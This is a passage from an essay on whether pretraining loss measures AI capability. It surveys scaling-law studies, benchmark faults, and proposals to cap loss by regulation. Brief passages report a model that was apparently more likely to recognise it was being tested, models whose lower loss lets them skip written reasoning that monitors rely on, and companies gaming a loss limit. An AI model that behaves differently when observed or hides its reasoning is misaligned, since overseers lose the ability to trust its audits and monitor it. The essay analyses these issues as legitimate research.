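The comparison with human learning also leaves out the advantage that the loss gives the model feedback on every token. Reinforcement learning on final answers may give only one number for a whole attempt, and it then strengthens every step of a successful attempt, including the mistaken ones. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". Although the loss is crude, it gives feedback thousands of times in a document, so a model can learn more from it than from a better-informed signal given once.

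### Patterns nobody wanted

*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, argues that abundant feedback is part of the problem. A model lowers its loss by learning every pattern it can find in the data, and most of those patterns are useless. A seven-year-old who sees a calculus problem ignores it, but a model in training has to try to predict the symbols.

The post's main example is a model trained to predict moves from every recorded game of chess. It would learn to play both well and badly, and to use an opening popular in the 1960s if the game seemed to come from that decade. The records take up several gigabytes, while Stockfish, a leading chess program, stores its method of evaluating positions in 3 or 4 megabytes. The post concludes that the data contain at least a thousand times more information than anyone needs to win.

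That ratio overstates how much a model wastes. Much of a game record consists of choices nobody could have predicted, which belong to the entropy and contain no general pattern to learn. A model may still memorise them, however, and Karpathy's observations support the post on this point. He says a model can recite a random sequence after training on it once or twice, which no person could do, and he considers people's poor memory an advantage because it forces them to look for general patterns. He estimated that the leading models of the time had around a trillion parameters, and he thinks a model with a billion could one day reason as well as much larger models and look up facts when it needed them.

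A model that learns to predict bad moves can still play good ones. Suppose that in one position amateurs find the best move 20 per cent of the time and spread their other choices evenly over ten worse moves, at 8 per cent each. A model that predicted these amateurs perfectly would give the best move the highest probability, so it would play that move every time if it always chose the most probable one. This fails when people make the same mistake. If 40 per cent of amateurs capture a pawn that is a trap, the model captures it too. A model that has also seen strong players can avoid some of these traps if the user asks for a strong player's move. The post itself suggests telling the model to pretend to be Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion.

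The post also argues that a model that learns everything must do worse at the things people care about, and cites the "no free lunch" theorem. That theorem averages over all possible problems, including ones in which the data are pure noise. A model can therefore improve on every problem people have while getting worse on problems that never arise. A model of fixed size could still face a trade-off, because parameters that store old chess fashions aren't available for anything else, but the theorem doesn't determine how large that trade-off is.

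To its credit, the post predicts that scores on new games at least as complex as chess will barely improve as new models appear, and that models will go on failing at novel, difficult problems in general. The second prediction has failed in mathematics, where OpenAI's lowest-loss models have produced new results. The author had dismissed success in mathematics competitions because similar problems might have been in the training data, but a new theorem can't have been. Post-training probably contributed a good deal to those results, but the author had argued that training on human feedback could not correct what a model learned in pretraining. When a commenter objected, the author agreed that enough data and computing power could overcome the inefficiency and said only that this would probably be very difficult. That is a much weaker claim than the post's conclusion that such models will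 never be superintelligent.

There is experimental evidence that unwanted patterns can do harm. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, found that pretraining text discussing misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against people's intentions, can make the final model less aligned. Adding synthetic examples of AI behaving well in high-stakes situations had the opposite effect, even with the original discussion left in. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a possible mechanism, in which such text shapes a model's beliefs about how people expect an AI to behave. The loss formula stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from human judgement about which text to include.

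Byrnes explains in *Foom & Doom 2* why a model might be more influenced by what it reads than a person is. When a model learns in pretraining that the next letter is "a", it also becomes disposed to write "a" in that context. In a person, predicting what somebody will do and doing it oneself are separate processes, and people imitate because they want to. Someone who sees a person they admire skateboarding may take it up, but seeing a person they despise do it makes them less likely to try. Pretraining has no step in which the model's opinion of a source affects whether it imitates that source.

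Yet this direct copying makes Byrnes fairly comfortable with the models of the time. Kind behaviour in human text usually stays kind when circumstances change, so a model that copies it will mostly behave the same way. He worries more about systems that learn chiefly from rewards for success, because they might learn to succeed by deceiving people. He therefore considers it partly a safety advantage that pretraining never exposes a model to the consequences of its output.

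### What the parallel with brains answers

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander replies to people who think that an AI is "just" a next-token predictor, whatever further training it receives. He argues that they confuse levels of explanation. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction. Within a lifetime, predictive coding builds a model of the world, which runs on neural machinery that people can't perceive. In this comparison, AI companies correspond to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding.

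A description of the process that shaped a system needn't describe what the system does. A person working on a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, although evolution shaped their brain for it. A child may have learned to add partly because addition predicts what a teacher will say after "three plus three is", but once they have learned, they simply add. Similarly, a model that learned arithmetic by predicting tokens may be doing arithmetic when it answers a question.

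This is a good answer to anyone who infers from a crude training rule that the model must think crudely, but Alexander shows only that a single criterion can produce a system that uses many. Researchers have to study a particular model to find out whether it checks facts or merely imitates the style of people who do.

One of his examples also counts against using the loss as a measure. Evolution shaped the human brain for having children, yet a monk can take a vow of celibacy because his brain is working in circumstances far from those that shaped it. If a trained system can depart this far from its training target, a low loss on familiar text is weak evidence of how a model will behave in new circumstances.

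Alexander calls the parallel close but not exact, and accepts that some of the differences may be important. A toddler who touches a stove, wrongly expecting it to be cool, gets burned. The toddler's action determines the next sensation, and the pain is a signal in addition to the prediction error. A model in pretraining reads the same next page whatever it predicted. Alexander leaves the differences between tokens and sensations for later writing, along with models' tendency to make things up, so his reply doesn't address the objections about consequences and sources.

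### Observations that would bear on the charges

Each charge can be tested if it is about trained models rather than the formula. To test whether one criterion is enough, researchers could train two models on the same text with the same computing power and give one an additional task, such as predicting how readers reacted to each passage. If that model reached the same abilities with far less text, that would support Marblestone's hunch. Maps of the brain could also show which signals train the cortex, but he expects that work to take years.

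Equal weighting matters if serious errors persist while trivial ones disappear. Human judges could grade errors from a series of models by the harm each would do, then compare how quickly errors of each grade decline as the loss falls. If dangerous errors declined at least as fast as harmless ones, equal weighting would matter little.

The charge about consequences can be tested by measuring how a model's error rate changes as it continues its own text. If it makes more mistakes per hundred tokens after 5,000 tokens than after 50, and the increase is much smaller when it continues text that people wrote, then its own output is causing much of the increase. A lower loss on human text might or might not reduce that difference.

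Researchers could use invented facts to test whether models discount poor sources. They could insert a claim into a few documents that resemble reference works and a contradictory claim into many that resemble careless forum posts, then ask the trained model which is true. If it chose the claim from the forum posts, it would be following repetition, as the critics fear. If it chose the claim from the reference works, it would have learned to weigh sources, even though the loss has no term for doing so. The experiment by Tice and colleagues gives the critics some support, but it concerned the kind of text the models read, and a model could be affected by that and still give some sources more weight than others.

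## Does lower loss mean a more capable model?

Kaplan takes a position between these two camps. He relies on the loss for research and accepts most of the advantages Pachocki sees in it, which the Chinese technology site 机器之心 lists in its account of the exchange, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, and it keeps falling after models have come close to full marks on ordinary tests. It may also give early signs of abilities nobody has tested yet, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

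Kaplan also considers the loss a much better guide to ability than the amount of computing used in training. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, the threshold in California's and New York's frontier AI laws. He argues that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in ability.

He objects to basing a limit on the loss. Such a limit would miss whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining, and companies could easily raise their loss on purpose. It would also push them towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is the more dangerous way to make a model stronger.

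### Gains after pretraining

Kaplan compares the loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to show how much the loss can miss. The research group Epoch AI built the original index by combining many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into a single scale.

| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
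| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measured loss on its own text and in its own units, so Claude's 0.279 and GPT-4o's 0.904 can't be compared. Within a company, models with similar losses can have very different scores. Scores rose by more than 10 points across the three Claude models with no visible change in loss, and o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

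According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI produced o1 and o3 by training a pretrained model further with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem in 5 per cent of its attempts, and reinforcement learning strengthens the successful attempts until it solves 60 per cent. Users get a far better system, but the loss measured before this training doesn't reflect the improvement. Measuring it again afterwards wouldn't help much, because the model's probabilities are no longer being trained to match ordinary text.

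A defender of the loss could reply that the base model already had the ability. In this example, it would find at least one correct solution in 50 attempts 92 per cent of the time, so further training may only have made the ability easier to use. That is roughly Pachocki's idea of "harnessing". The reply is less convincing for abilities that are very rare in the base model. If only one attempt in a million succeeds, 50 attempts will almost never find a solution, and it is hard to argue that the model could already solve the problem. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether "capable" describes what a model could be made to do or what it does when someone asks.

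Kaplan's figures also contain some evidence that lower loss means a more capable model. OpenAI trained neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 to reason at length before answering, so they are a fairer comparison than GPT-4.5 and o3. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that the loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most. This makes the loss a poor basis for a safety limit, because regulators mostly worry about the most a model can do.

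Among Anthropic's models from 2026, lower loss went closely with a higher score on the index. 机器之心 gives both figures for seven of them, four released and three internal. From Fable 5 to the internal model of November, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. The correlation between loss and score across the seven is −0.95, where −1 would mean that all seven lie on a falling straight line. A line fitted to the other six predicts a score of 184.8 for the November model, 1.5 points below its actual score.

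This is good support for Kaplan's use of the loss in forecasting, but it doesn't prove that the lower loss caused the higher scores, because Anthropic was presumably also improving its post-training over the same months. A lower loss also didn't always come with a higher score. Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 with a loss of 0.243, while an internal model from August scored 175.8 with a lower loss of 0.238.

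The two measures agree less well for OpenAI. METR found that the loss of the company's models fell faster after early 2026, but their scores on the Epoch index showed no matching acceleration. Perhaps the extra improvement in prediction helped less with the benchmark tasks. But there is no natural way to convert between loss and index points, and a point on the index may represent more ability near the top than near the bottom.

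### What a limit would encourage

A company that wanted to stay under a limit could make its loss look worse in several ways without weakening the finished model. Developers normally reduce the size of the training steps towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and the company could change how it does this. It could add a second training objective, or replace next-token prediction with a method such as text diffusion, which produces a passage by gradually refining all of it. It could also let the format of its training text drift away from that of the test text.

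Kaplan points out that no customer pays for a low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by raising it. Lowering a model's score on a capability index is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about how good it is, and an auditor would have a better chance of catching a lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that it may be unclear what counts as cheating, since a company might, for instance, have honest reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once. They still favour the perplexity limit, and expect auditors would notice the worst abuses and could improve the rules over time.

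Kaplan bases his worry about reinforcement learning on four models that Anthropic post-trained at the same time. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. He suggests that a stronger base model learns the intended lesson from alignment training more easily. A weaker base model would need more reinforcement learning to reach the same ability, so any mistake in the rewards would do more damage. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, so such mistakes could occur in many places.

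Kaplan admits that the evidence is thin. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour during the audit. Lower loss also has a drawback, since OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well.

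Larsen and his co-authors raise a more basic problem with treating the loss as the main measure. They think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into an AI researcher better than any human. If so, the most important gains of the next few years could come without any fall in the loss.

### Comparing base models

None of this shows that the loss is a poor measure of base models, which it was designed to measure. The best-known evidence in its favour is *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which compared models' benchmark scores with how well they compressed text. It measured compression in bits per character, which removes the effect of different tokenizers. The scores, averaged over several areas, rose almost linearly as compression improved, which the paper calls a "universal principle".

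The correlation was also strong on individual benchmarks. It was −0.951 on TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions), −0.890 on MMLU (mostly exam questions) and −0.881 on HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible ending for a short description). On every coding benchmark, it was between −0.9 and −1.

Correlations like these are easier to get from models that differ widely, because almost any measure will separate a very weak model from a very strong one. Suppose the correlation across such a group is −0.9. Among models whose losses are spread only a quarter as widely, with the same scatter of scores around the line, the correlation falls to −0.46. Someone choosing between two leading models is comparing models with similar losses, so loss could be an excellent guide to progress over several years and still be a poor guide to which current model to use.

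The correlation also depends on the text used to measure compression. When Huang and colleagues used textbooks instead of general web pages, the correlation with MMLU strengthened from −0.890 to −0.930, because textbooks are closer to what MMLU tests. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) objects that earlier work treated code like any other language, although code has strict rules and its own forms of abstraction. It tested models on a wider range of programming tasks and found a logarithmic relationship instead of the linear one found earlier. This still supports the link between compression and ability, but extending the straight line far enough would produce bad forecasts.

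### The 39 per cent result

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at tasks one by one, using an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues that had measured both loss and performance on 46 downstream tasks. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

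Loss can still be related to ability on the 61 per cent of tasks classed as unpredictable, because that class includes tasks where scores jump suddenly, even though the models with lower loss do better. But the result does show that we can't assume a line fitted to a few small models' scores on one task will hold for a large model. Averages over many tasks can still be predictable, since the irregularities in individual tasks partly cancel, and this probably explains much of the contrast with Huang's straight line.

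Lourie and colleagues also found that changing the text used to compute loss could reverse a comparison between models. They tested models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in the form of a conversation. When loss was computed on C4, the models trained on RedPajama reached good CoQA scores at a higher loss than those trained on C4. The order reversed when loss was computed on code in 100 programming languages, although the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

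Small details of the tests also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores followed a steady trend as loss fell in one project but went up and down in another, which gave the models fewer answers to choose from. One project found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, apparently because its models were too similar in loss.

These results come from two existing projects, whose models were far smaller than today's. Lourie and his co-authors allow that better methods might make such forecasts reliable, just as better methods once made neural network training reliable.

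### How a smooth loss gives jumpy scores

Part of the explanation lies in how benchmarks turn probabilities into marks. In a typical multiple-choice test, the program gives a mark if the right option has a higher probability than each of the wrong ones. The loss, on the other hand, depends only on the probability of the right answer. Suppose three models of increasing size answer the same question as follows:

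| Model | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | Loss on the right answer (nats) | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Large | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1 |

The small model puts most of its probability on words that aren't among the options, but still scores 1. The medium model has learned what kind of answer fits the question, which raises the probability of a tempting wrong answer more than that of the right one. The loss improves with each larger model, while the score goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1.

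Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced this effect across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed the calculation step by step from the log probability of the right answer to the final score, and found that the relationship with model size weakened along the way. Predicting scores therefore requires predicting how probability will shift among the specific wrong answers, and the loss on the right answer doesn't provide that information.

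Tests that require a whole answer to be correct can also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent accuracy per token, it gets the whole answer right about 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, about 60 per cent of the time. Awarding partial marks would reveal the improvement earlier.

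However, Lourie and colleagues cite tasks on which sudden improvements remained even after researchers changed the scoring. On these tasks, a model may really acquire a skill abruptly, and the skill may affect too few tokens to noticeably change the average loss.

### When loss falls and translation gets worse

Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*. They pretrained models on different amounts and mixtures of text, trained each one further on translation, and measured its loss on human translations and the quality of the translations it wrote. They scored quality with BLEU, which counts how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human translation.

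When the pretraining text suited the languages, more pretraining improved both loss and BLEU in a regular way. When it suited them less well, loss kept falling but BLEU sometimes fluctuated or got worse. This is a stronger result than a mismatch between loss on web pages and exam performance, because both measurements concerned the same task.

A model that writes a whole translation has to continue from its own words, so early mistakes can lower its BLEU score without affecting its loss. BLEU is also flawed, since it penalises a good translation that uses different words from the reference translation. But the researchers saw similar disagreements between loss and other measures of quality, so BLEU's flaws are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

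### Forecasting scores more directly

Many developers try to get around these problems in two steps. They forecast a loss, often the loss on a task's correct answers, from the size of the planned training run, and then forecast the benchmark score from that loss. An error in the first forecast carries over to the second. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski et al., 2025) instead forecasts benchmark accuracy directly from the size of the training run. When the ratio of training tokens to parameters was fixed, a simple formula fitted accuracy on several popular benchmarks and forecast the accuracy of larger models better than the two-step method did.

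Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, keep the loss and ask when it can be trusted. They start from a standard formula for how loss depends on size:

loss = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

Here p is the number of parameters and d the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and researchers estimate the other constants from small models. The paper fitted the formula to models with between 4 and 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. With only 4 combinations of training settings tried at each size, there was no visible pattern, but with 256 the forecast was accurate. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the size of the training steps, so a poorly chosen setting can hide the trend.

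This lets researchers forecast the loss with little compute. To predict ability from loss, Lourie and colleagues assume that models with the same loss have the same abilities, citing earlier evidence that this holds if the pretraining data stay the same. On that assumption, a laboratory can use the loss to choose between two designs for a model trained on the same text. It has much less reason to use the loss to choose between two collections of text, and choosing the text is a large part of how developers improve their models.

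### Benchmarks are proxies too

The evidence so far equates benchmark scores with ability, but the scores have many faults. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 per cent in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 per cent. A model with a far lower loss than GPT-4.1 could therefore gain very little on MMLU, and a flat score would only show that scores were already near the test's practical maximum.

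An index such as Epoch's avoids that problem by adding harder benchmarks, but it still reduces many abilities to one number. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering part, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. Someone choosing a model to write software by the overall score would have picked the wrong one.

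Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch's tasks included graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools for themselves, and Epoch's staff graded the results by the standard they expect of colleagues. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the highest score, 65 per cent.

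*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's work. None met the standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the Epoch index.

The test reflects one employer's standard of good work, and another employer might have been easier to satisfy. But it measured something close to what most people mean by capable, and a model could lead the index and still fail it. So when loss and benchmark scores disagree, the loss is not necessarily the worse measure.

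### What would settle the question

People outside the companies can't compare the two leading models to find out whether loss predicts performance on real work better than benchmarks do. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 was measured on Anthropic's text and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 on OpenAI's code, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

A shared dataset would make the comparison possible, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build one fairly easily. It would need many kinds of text, written after the models' training ended and kept secret, and the loss would have to be calculated per character. People could then grade real work by the same models. If the best predictors also did the best work, that would support Pachocki's view that the loss measures an underlying intelligence. If two models had the same loss but one did much better work, the difference would probably come from post-training.

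To properly separate the effects of loss and post-training, researchers would need to vary one at a time. They could give the same post-training to several base models with different losses, and several kinds of post-training to one base model, then have people grade real work done by each resulting model. Kaplan's comparisons resemble the second half of this experiment, but companies change many things between releases and don't publish what they changed.

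Forecasts would be the most convincing evidence, since it is easy to find a pattern in models that already exist. OpenAI has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, and Anthropic has one with a loss of 0.225, both lower than the loss of any model the companies sell. 机器之心 reports that the two companies have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to employees'. Before testing the next such model, an evaluator could record a forecast, based only on its loss, of how well it will do on work graded by people.

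## Do models with equal loss learn the same thing?

Anyone who forecasts from loss alone assumes that two models with the same loss have learned much the same things. Lourie and colleagues made this assumption when they used small models to plan large ones. Two earlier studies had found conflicting evidence on it. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models of very different sizes performed alike once their losses were equal. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) produced models with almost identical losses but clearly different performance.

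### Many models on one curve

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same training text, tokenizer and basic design for all of them. In the main experiment, they trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 tasks, six in English and six in Chinese. The tasks included general knowledge, reading comprehension, exam questions and math word problems.

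For each task, the scores of all three models fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. A small model late in its training scored about the same as a large model that had reached the same loss much earlier. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, the correlation between loss and score was −0.994. With that correlation, scores with a standard deviation of 15 points would typically scatter only 1.6 points around a straight line.

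On MMLU, a similar Chinese test and the mathematics problems in both languages, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. The same turning point appeared on MMLU and the Chinese test when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct answers.

Copies saved from one training run share a history, so they are not independent evidence. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, on between 33 and 500 billion tokens, and the results again fell on common curves. But these models all scored close to chance on the four harder tasks, so for those tasks the finding that size makes no difference at equal loss depends on three training runs.

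### Equal loss, different performance

Liu, Xie and colleagues mostly trained their models to fill in a hidden token from the words on both sides of it. This task differs from next-token prediction but uses the same logarithmic loss. They generated the training text from known rules, so they could calculate its entropy and confirm that the models had almost reached the lowest possible loss, a state they call the saturation regime.

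One dataset came from an artificial grammar, and the tasks were to identify grammatical categories at certain points in a sentence's structure. To test each model, the researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier on the numbers it computes internally, a method called linear probing. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar data and by 4.5 and 2.0 points on two other datasets. Accuracy also kept rising after the loss stopped falling.

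They then trained a model with an extra objective designed to worsen its performance on later tasks without raising its loss. For comparison, they gave the classifier only the true probabilities, as if the model were a huge look-up table.

| Model | Loss (lowest possible: 3.196) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
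| Look-up table of true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has a perfect loss but the lowest accuracy on both tasks. So normal training must have given the model something useful beyond good probabilities.

The same paper gives a simpler example of what this could be. Suppose the training data are strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the model has to fill in one hidden bracket. One network counts the brackets and supplies whichever kind is missing. Another combines many random features, weighted to give the right answers. Both networks predict the hidden bracket perfectly. If the new task is to measure how unbalanced an arbitrary string is, the first network already computes the answer, but the second network's features are unrelated to the task.

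The researchers think that training favours solutions like the first because they are flatter, meaning that small changes to the parameters raise the loss less. Even at the lowest possible loss, each batch of text contains unpredictable tokens that keep changing the parameters. The paper proves that, under simplified conditions, these changes gradually move a model towards flatter solutions. In the experiments, the model with the spoiling objective had more than twice the curvature of the normal one, and its accuracy on a third task was 50.2 per cent, compared with 55.7 per cent for the normal model. However, the proof covers a basic training method and the experiments used a more elaborate one called AdamW, so the proof offers only a plausible explanation of the results.

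### How both results can hold

On this disagreement, Du and colleagues point out that large language models were then far from the saturation regime, where loss is close to its minimum. While a model still has a lot to learn, a fall in loss probably reflects knowledge that helps with many tasks, and this could outweigh other differences between models. Near the minimum, models' losses barely differ, so loss can explain little about how the models differ in other ways.

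They also tested their models by prompting, giving a model a question and using its answer. The answer depends directly on the model's output probabilities, which the loss also measures. Linear probing instead uses the model's internal numbers, which can differ between two models with identical outputs.

Another difference is that Du's models varied only in size and in the amount of text they read. Nobody tried to produce a model with normal loss but impaired abilities. The study therefore shows that models trained in the same way on the same text perform alike at equal loss.

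The two studies still disagree about model size. The advantage of larger models may appear only near the lowest possible loss, or only in probing. Applying linear probes to Du's saved copies of models with equal loss but different sizes would help show which. It is also hard to tell which study better describes the models of 2026, because nobody knows how close those models are to saturation.

### Prompts the data never contain

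In both studies, the tasks resembled something in the training data. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) explain in *Position* why equal loss is even less informative about prompts that don't appear in that data.

One example is a language whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". Every string obeys two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. A model that has learned the language perfectly will continue "aab" with "b". But the language doesn't determine how the model should continue "abaa", which already breaks the second rule. The model could add "bb" to make three of each letter, which would satisfy the first rule, or it could stop at once.

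The expected loss on a string is a weighted sum over prompts:

expected loss = Σ (probability of the prompt) × (expected loss on the token that follows it)

The prompt "abaa" has a probability of zero, so it adds nothing to the loss, whatever the model does. Two models can agree on every string in the language and have exactly the same loss, but continue "abaa" differently. No amount of data from the language can determine how a model continues "abaa", because none of it would contain that prompt. Statisticians call such behaviour non-identifiable.

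The researchers trained small models on this language and gave them eight-letter prompts that broke its rules. After normal training, the models' completions made the numbers of a's and b's equal 43.7 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 34 to 63 per cent across 20 runs. The researchers then trained some models further on rule-breaking strings. Models trained on strings with unequal numbers never made the numbers equal, while those trained on strings with equal numbers did so 83 per cent of the time.

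The three groups had losses of 0.0215, 0.0223 and 0.0199 nats on held-out strings. The models that followed the rule most often had the lowest loss, but no one could infer from a difference of 0.0024 nats that one group always breaks the rule and another usually follows it.

The models never followed the rule on these prompts before training, so training raised the rate from zero to 43.7 per cent, even though the loss did not reward following the rule there. Researchers call the cause inductive bias, a learner's tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Flatness may be one source of this bias.

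Few prompts have a probability of exactly zero in ordinary text, so Reizinger and colleagues also prove a result about rare prompts. They start with a model that can learn a task from examples in its prompt, and change it only on prompts that consist of n examples followed by a question. On those prompts, they make the second most probable answer slightly more probable than the best one, so the altered model's top answer is always wrong. These prompts become rarer with every added example, and the upper bound on the KL divergence between the two models shrinks in proportion. If each example halves that bound, the divergence over the whole text is less than a millionth of a nat with 20 examples.

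The proof shows that such a model exists, but ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce it. According to *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025), if a model is close enough to the true probabilities, no test can reliably distinguish its continuations from real ones. If the divergence is D nats per token, a test that examines k tokens can flag real and generated text at rates that differ by at most √(kD/2). With 100 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001, that is 7 percentage points. With a divergence of 0.05, the formula gives more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee also covers only continuations of text like the training data, so it doesn't apply to "abaa".

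### A shortcut in path-finding

A model can also fail on the kind of problem it was trained on. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed this with simple maps. Each map has a starting point in the middle and several arms leading outwards, with the goal at the end of one arm. The model reads the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write out the points on the path from start to goal in order.

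The only difficult step is choosing the arm. An easy way to do this is to work backwards from the goal, since only one connection leads to each point. A model that did this could then write the whole path in the right order.

During training, however, the model is given the correct earlier points when it predicts each later one. To predict the third point, it can find the second in the list and copy the point connected to it, without using the goal. The paper calls this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from its trainer.

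Once the model has learned the shortcut, planning helps it predict only one token, the first point after the start, so it has very little to learn planning from. To predict that token correctly, the model has to combine a chain of backward steps, and a chain with one wrong step does no better than a guess. If there were 10 possible operations at each of five steps, the model would have to find the one combination in 100,000 that works, with no sign that it was getting closer.

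The researchers trained several models on up to 200,000 maps, including a large version of GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text. The models eventually fitted the training maps perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. When given the first point of a randomly chosen arm, most of the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

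The loss on held-out maps would reveal this failure. On the first point, a model that plans would have a loss of almost zero, while a model that guesses among five arms would have a loss of at least ln 5, or 1.61 nats. But the loss is a poor training signal here, because a model that planned and a model that combined the shortcut with memorised first points would have nearly the same loss on the training maps.

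When the researchers reversed the answers, so that models wrote the path from the goal back to the start, even models trained from scratch could learn the task with the same loss formula. The researchers also tried hiding the correct earlier points during training, which removes the shortcut. This worked on some of the easier maps, but in most cases the models couldn't even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) treats these inconsistent results as further evidence that the earlier points are the problem.

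Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that stories could cause the same failure. An author may plan a character's past to resolve a conflict that readers meet first. In training, a model is given both the conflict and the past before it predicts the resolution, so it could learn to write resolutions without learning to plan for them. They did not test this. They also accept that written reasoning can make difficult tasks learnable, and a model that wrote out the backward path before its answer would no longer have to guess which arm to take. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, so the failure may matter less for them.

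### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, converted the positions of the planets and suns into tokens and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then fine-tuned the model, training it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet at each point in its orbit, with 1 per cent of the true forces as examples. A model that already used Newton's law internally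 should have needed few examples, but this model's force predictions were poor.

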